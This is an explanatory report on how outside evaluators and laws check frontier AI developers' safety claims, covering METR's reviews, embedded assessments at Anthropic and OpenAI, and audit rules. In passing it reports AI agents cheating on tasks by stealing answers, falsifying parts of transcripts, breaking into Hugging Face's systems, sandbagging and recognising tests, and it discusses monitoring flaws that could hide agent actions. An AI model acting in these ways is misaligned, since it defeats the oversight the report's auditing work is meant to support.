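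| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting every theft as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that steals an answer might have been able to do the task. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a capable model. Counting them as successes treats stealing an answer as equivalent to working it out.

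The problem had grown quickly. Counting detected cheating as success raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by roughly 40%, from about 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, doing so multiplied the estimate by at least 24. METR did not consider any of the three new figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It did not expect the model to make fully automated AI research possible, or to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. For these judgments, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The scores helped to make up for the lack of a usable measurement by METR, whereas those OpenAI had shared for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supported one.

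If OpenAI had reported scores that were too low, METR could hardly have detected this from its own data. A true horizon of 12 hours and one of 200 hours would both have been compatible with at least one of its estimates. The trend offered some protection, since a sudden leap would be surprising, but it couldn't rule one out. Once the model was public, outsiders could rerun any public benchmark, but they could not check scores from private tests or stronger models that OpenAI had not released.

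METR tested the model's abilities more than its alignment, but it found some reassurance in the incidents OpenAI had shared. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

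That argument holds only if OpenAI's monitoring is good and its account of incidents is reasonably complete. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that researchers working inside OpenAI that summer found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the journalist Moody describes another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki. OpenAI apparently knew about it many months before telling the public. Moody does not say whether OpenAI told METR, and outsiders have no obvious way to find out.

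OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential material and not judge its conclusions, and the review did not change those conclusions. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Outsiders would also have found those conclusions the hardest to reproduce.

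### Comparing Anthropic's public and private accounts

In its second company assessment, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR covered only Anthropic and asked how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR received data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though it was very unsure of that share.

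This access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought a total above two was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

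METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

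The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not plainly false, and the comparison does not show that anyone meant to mislead. But readers who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public report, including any outside evaluator, could not have known how close the estimate was to 2 or that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of another part of the August report, which was still the company's own account. They could question its reasoning but had no raw data to compare it with. For the assessment of research speed, METR also had the data. To mislead METR there, Anthropic would have needed false figures that agreed with its training records, its computing use and its staff's accounts.

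The public learned less from this access than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

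METR therefore had to trust Anthropic less than it had trusted OpenAI over GPT-5. Readers, however, had to trust METR more, because few people outside METR and Anthropic could notice if METR misread the evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What a written answer is worth

METR has strong practical reasons to ask companies questions. Its whole evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took about two weeks, and OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist in five days. No outside test of any length could show directly what OpenAI had rewarded during training. Developers can also explain technical details in confidence that they would never publish, and METR thinks it is reasonable for them to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal those details.

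Specific questions can also expose honest mistakes. If an evaluator asks a manager whether anyone trained against a model's reasoning, the manager may check and discover that someone did. Even if no one checks, the company has committed to an answer. If a former employee or a leaked record later contradicts that answer, the company will find it harder to claim it never considered the matter.

A written answer deters lying only if a false one has a reasonable chance of being exposed. Suppose a company gains B if its false answer goes unexposed and loses P if it is exposed. With a 5% chance of exposure, the company loses more than it gains on average only if P is more than 19 times B. Putting the answer in writing may raise P, but it does little to raise the chance of exposure. Keeping the answer confidential may lower both, because the public can't hold a company to an answer it hasn't seen.

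A company that set out to deceive METR could do so in its written answers. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic had given METR unredacted drafts and other material. METR said that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review, and that verification would become more important.

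METR also depends on the companies for access. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. One reader commented under the summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This dependence may make METR slower to challenge a doubtful answer, but it has not stopped METR from criticising companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey of model use that was too small and had questions that were too coarse. METR could see those faults from the reasoning and the survey's design, but would have found it much harder to fault a well-argued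 report based on false data.

Spot checks would make written answers more useful. Suppose a company answers 20 questions, one of them falsely, and METR then picks four at random and asks for the underlying records. If the records always reveal a false answer, METR has a 20% chance of catching it, and a penalty just over four times the gain from lying is enough to deter it. The company must not know in advance which answers METR will pick. METR would also need access to training records, internal logs and staff, well beyond the model access and written answers it had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

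## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders check some of the facts that METR had previously accepted as written statements. In an embedded assessment, external evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Most earlier evaluators sent prompts to a model through an interface and studied its answers. They learned how the model behaved in their tests, but they relied on the company's description of everything around the model, such as the monitoring of agents that staff use internally.

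*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators compare evidence from a company's systems, staff and documents. Suppose a developer says that its monitor covers every internal agent and catches 90% of harmful actions. An embedded evaluator can send test activity through the live system to see whether the monitor notices it, recalculate the 90% from the original records, and ask the staff who review warnings how quickly they respond. Sending test activity is a form of re-performance, which the PCAOB ranks as the strongest method of testing controls. An evaluator who had access only through an interface could test the model but not the monitor. The developer could build her a copy of the monitor, but she would struggle to verify that it matched the one in use, which changes often.

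An embedded evaluator can also examine a model before its training ends. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. Someone who tests only the finished model can't see this change. If a model stops writing down a troubling line of reasoning later in training, the finished version may show no sign of it.

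### The first assessments

According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could and could not examine.

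OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The lack of comment on OpenAI's safeguards in the report therefore does not mean that the investigators approved of them.

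The original plan was for two days on site. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back a third time to study 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. In total, they received about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another. At their request, they also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received a transcript from before the main period.

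The investigators checked the two sets of records against each other by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If a tenth of the messages had come from missing agents, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included at least one of those messages. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the check would not have revealed material missing from both.

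The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or query the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The investigators could read transcripts of what the model had done, but could not rerun it under different conditions to test an explanation. The transcripts were not fully reliable, because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

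The three investigators had direct access to the evidence, but many transcripts were far too long for them to read. They had agents do most of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company they were investigating. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look more innocent. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but a fully manual investigation would have been impossible in six days.

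METR and Redwood Research, with one researcher each, also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. They found the flaw mentioned earlier, which could have hidden an agent's actions. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Even with inside access, they still had to trust OpenAI about the repairs. The review covered the system only as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

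### What the autumn agreements allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space, and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions in their own words. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

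Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and in October METR was the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

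| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of model architecture | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |
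| Publication | No veto or prior approval | OpenAI sees the report first, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | None, though METR gets free use of models | None, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because it will examine at least one such model and outsiders have no other way to test it. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

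The other three agreements differ in purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's role is therefore closer to strengthening OpenAI's internal controls than to checking them from outside.

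OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the company can ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable while a developer fixes an exploitable weakness, but a long one would leave the public relying on assurances the assessor already knows are wrong.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The published terms support him, at least for Transluce. Anthropic's written terms are stronger, but a narrow category of redaction can still cover the most useful evidence, as happened in METR's review of research speed at Anthropic.

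### Incentives on both sides

Developers have reasons to limit what evaluators see. An evaluator might later take trade secrets to a competitor, or hold documents that a court could demand. Charnock and colleagues point out that a US court once ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in accepts risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. But the developer also benefits if evaluators find a weakness before it causes an incident. OpenAI, for example, said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delays to its research.

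Evaluators need access that companies can refuse. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received only four and had to narrow its assessment, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees.

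Wijk and colleagues wrote the report on the Hugging Face investigation knowing that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The earlier audit game shows how such pressure could cancel the benefit of access. In that game, the share of false reports among those reaching the auditor was q = k / (dL), where k is the cost of a test, d is its accuracy, and L is the value of an exposure to the auditor. Suppose d is 0.8, L is 100, and working inside the company halves k from 8 to 4. Then q falls from 10% to 5%. But if exposing a false report also means losing access worth 50 to the evaluator, L falls to 50, so she has less reason to test and q returns to 10%.

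Other business with the developer has the same effect as the fear of losing access. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September and is paying for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. KPBS found that their press releases about the evaluation did not address the potential conflict of interest. Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but an unfavourable report could put their employer's other income from Anthropic at risk.

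A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Charnock and colleagues agree and would also rule out payments that depend on the result. A fixed fee is less of a problem, since companies also pay their auditors. Refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent, as METR's disclosures about access show.

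### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI blamed his dismissal on how he communicated with METR but did not tell him what he had done wrong. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual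 property.

OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns and says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, adds that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

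The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can enforce confidentiality and still want outside scrutiny, and OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors about six weeks later. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and may answer only the questions an evaluator asks. The evaluator would then lose unprompted remarks about where to look, which are one of the main advantages of working on site.

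Clear rules on what employees may say would help. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except on listed topics. One of these is model architecture, which matters for safety because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The dismissed researchers had raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs that would make systems harder to understand or control. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already relied on companies' statements about architecture. If staff can't discuss the details with METR, its later judgements will still depend partly on what the company says.

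### How long to stay and whom to tell

METR's pilot at Anthropic lasted three weeks and covered only part of the monitoring system, while the Hugging Face investigation took three times as long as planned. Charnock and colleagues conclude that a fixed period may end before evaluators know what to examine. They suggest continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators could then check that repairs work and notice when a new system makes an old finding irrelevant. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

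An evaluator who works permanently beside the same people may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with the developer or a competitor. However, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Because so few qualified people are available, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator's coworkers outside the company could review the findings instead. After the Anthropic pilot, METR shared only a redacted version of the 26-page report with some of its own staff, so such reviewers would need better access.

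If continuous assessment isn't feasible, the timing of visits matters, because a company that knows the date can tidy its documents and prepare its staff. Unannounced visits prevent this. A secret audit schedule worked for the same reason in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, and nuclear and food inspectors already make unannounced visits. Such visits are harder to arrange at an AI developer, which may need to vet visitors and supervise their access. They also add little where the evidence is hard to alter at short notice, so they are more useful for checking an agent's permissions, which can change in an afternoon, than for checking the records of a long training run.

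An evaluator who finds a serious problem needs to be able to report it to someone other than the managers responsible. Charnock and colleagues propose sending findings first to a named senior employee, then sending serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. Eventually, a government agency should also hear about the worst cases if the company has failed to act. Transluce can already take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee has formally requested delays to models at least twice, according to court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance. The group notes that details of when and why it did so are lacking.

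### Does closeness help or encourage deference?

The evidence that embedded evaluators detect more comes from a few cases. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, they found weaknesses in monitoring that nobody could have tested through a model's interface. The Hugging Face investigators got a much fuller set of transcripts when they returned to OpenAI's site. But nobody knows how many weaknesses the embedded evaluators missed, and no remote team searched the same systems for comparison, so these cases don't establish a detection rate.

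There is also some evidence that evaluators defer to developers. The Hugging Face investigators said the relationship affected their drafting. After the monitoring review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared ten weeks after the work ended. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. But METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report for understating how much the company's research had sped up, even though it had staff there by then. No public case shows an embedded evaluator dropping a serious finding to please a developer, but such a case would be hard for outsiders to discover.

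Researchers could measure detection by planting harmless faults in a monitoring system and asking embedded and remote teams to find them. Measuring deference would require someone independent to compare each private report with its published version and judge whether the criticism had been softened. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do this for Transluce, since it will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce has also promised to publish every request it makes for further access and whether OpenAI granted it.

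## What laws and audit standards let an evaluator take on trust

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decided how much to show the evaluators in their offices. A law can take some of those decisions away from a developer by specifying what an outside evaluator must check, what she may see, whether the developer's tests can replace hers, and the penalty for a false statement.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, all based on the same template. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

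| | What an outsider must check | Her access | Can the developer's tests replace hers? | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary | No rule | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | The model | "Adequate" access, information and time | Only under two exceptions | No fine in the Code; enforcement is under the AI Act |
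| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Published documents | Yes | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | Not specified | Not specified | None |

### The Illinois audit

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check that it complies.

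The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Suppose the developer promises to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons and to hold back any that scores above 60%. If a model deliberately underperforms and scores 40%, the developer can release the model and still pass the audit, because the developer did what it promised.

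The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The Act doesn't specifically mention running the model. The developer can require her to read documents on its premises and restrict her note-taking and copying. These rules protect secrets, but they make it harder for her to compare what she read with what someone tells her months later.

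The Act does not specify how far the auditor may rely on the developer's own tests. She must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in company audits would mean doing some substantive work on every relevant claim. AI safety has no settled equivalent, so one auditor might rerun the important evaluations while another only confirms that they took place. Her report must describe her methods and the information she reviewed, which should show which approach she took. But the developer may redact the report before publishing it, and the state's Attorney General also receives a redacted copy.

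The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. An auditor will often learn about weak controls from staff. The Act protects safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but not to the auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might reasonably want that protection before speaking to the auditor.

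A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Skipping the audit carries the same maximum fines. Suppose a false assurance earns a developer $10 million if nobody exposes it, but exposure wipes out that gain and brings a $1 million fine. The fine deters the lie only if the chance of exposure is above 91%. Lost customers or investor lawsuits might deter it at a lower chance of exposure, but only the Attorney General can sue under the Act.

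The Act exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose model produced misleading test results would probably qualify. The developer might not qualify if it knew that the model usually recognised those tests but didn't disclose this.

### Outside testing under the EU Code

The EU comes closer to requiring a substantive test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators may need access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, past test results or a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

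A developer can avoid outside testing if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough.

The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The developer's tests therefore determine whether an outsider tests the model at all. A model that deliberately underperformed on those benchmarks could avoid the evaluation most likely to detect this. The Code does require developers to use methods that minimise this danger.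 They must also justify the exemption to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, but most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. If a model misbehaves in one run in 20, five samples will miss it 77% of the time. As with the invoices in the audit risk model, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 59 samples. These figures hold only if the developer drew the samples honestly.

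The Code also requires developers to describe the limits of their safeguards, for example if training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to identify. That information would help the AI Office judge how far to trust a clean test result when a developer has trained on its internal tests.

After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections apply to models on the market, so they wouldn't help Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

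The Code has no fines of its own. Under the timetable announced in July 2025, the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

### Published promises without a required check

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report the results of their risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they must also disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any", and regularly send the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law does not require anyone outside the company to confirm this information. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier California proposals included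 third-party audits, but the final law left them out.

California does prohibit materially false statements. Legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the current maximum as $1 million.

New York's amended RAISE Act also relies on disclosure, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. From January 2027, large developers there must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

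Publication still helps outsiders, because they can compare a developer's dated promises with what later comes to light. Incident reports could provide some of that evidence. In Illinois, for example, a developer must report when a model, outside of testing, deceives it to evade its monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But usually only the developer is in a position to know about such an incident, and if its monitoring is poor, it may not detect anything to report.

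The White House accord requires an outside check of controls, at least on paper. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises internal controls over its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, along with President Trump.

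The external assessment tests whether controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A monitor can operate as intended and still miss the behaviour that matters, so company auditors also test a control's design.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. Developers could then choose to follow the federal law instead of the Illinois rules, but only if Illinois judged the federal audit requirements at least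 substantially equivalent to its own.

### How much honesty an audit assumes

None of these laws or standards specifies how much deception an auditor must be able to detect. Brundage and colleagues address this with their four proposed levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows what each level implies about the developer's honesty.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the developer | Status in January 2026 |
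|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Its statements are mostly true | Recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | It may be careless or selective, but has not organised an elaborate fraud | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | It may be deceiving her, and she can't fully rule this out | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing she can't check; she can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

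A clean report at AAL-1 therefore means that the developer seems safe if it told the truth. METR's report on GPT-5 was this kind of report. The Illinois Act gives auditors enough access to reach AAL-2 if they are thorough, but a much weaker audit might also satisfy the Act.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If audits are yearly, the developer may have replaced the model or its monitoring long before the next report.

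A separate scale describes what an evaluator can see. The EU Code requires "appropriate" access in several places and loosely defines the word as suited to the purpose, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative" methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an access level (AL) for each of these standards.

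At AL1, which they regard as current best practice, the evaluator can question the model and read its answers but receives little other information. They think this may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2, the state of the art, adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about the model. At AL3, the more innovative standard, the evaluator can examine the internals fully and retrain the model.

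The auditing games suggest that these differences in access matter. The team that failed to find the hidden objective had only AL1 access, and the training that exposed the sandbagger Cedar would require AL3. But even an evaluator with AL3 access depends on the developer's honesty about other things, such as whether the model being tested is the one in use.

### When the vendor controls the evidence

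Rules on access also affect how hard a developer tries to make its product safe. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that sells an AI system to a business. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer sees both choices, adopts the system and decides how closely to monitor it.

A regulator can penalise the vendor for harm only if there is usable evidence. Making the system easier to audit creates evidence against the vendor, so the vendor makes it only as auditable as customers require. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance" if the vendor also prevents less harm than would be best for society.

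Monitoring is useful to the customer if evidence of harm helps it win compensation or threaten to leave. Lock-in, where switching to another vendor is difficult or expensive, weakens that threat.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 − x, where x is the vendor's effort to prevent it. Minimum auditability is 0.2, and m is the customer's monitoring. The chance that these two produce usable evidence is

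p = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)

The customer monitors until a little more would cost as much as it would recover. With switching cost s, this gives

m = [(0.6 − x) / (1 + s)] × exp(−0.2 − m)

The vendor likewise prevents harm until further effort would cost more than it saves in penalties:

x = p + Δ + (1 − p) × m / (1 + m)

up to a maximum of 0.6. Here Δ is the vendor's additional exposure to penalties because of independent audits. The last term is there because the vendor knows that customers will monitor a safer product less, which gives it another reason to prevent harm.

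The table shows their three cases, plus two with Δ = 0.2 calculated from the same equations.

| Switching cost (s) | Audit exposure (Δ) | Customer's monitoring (m) | Chance of evidence without audits (p) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 21% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 26% | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 19% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 18% | 0 |

Portability, which makes switching easier, cuts expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27 by itself. Strong audits can bring it to zero with or without portability, since a Δ of about 0.42 eliminates harm however high the switching cost is. Disclosure rules also help. If customers or the law doubled the minimum auditability to 0.4, harm would fall to about 0.25 even with high lock-in and no independent audits.

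As audit rights grow, audits make the vendor prevent more harm, so customers have less to recover and monitor less. They stop monitoring when there is no harm left. This resembles crowding out, but the fall in monitoring reduces the benefit of audits without ever reversing it.

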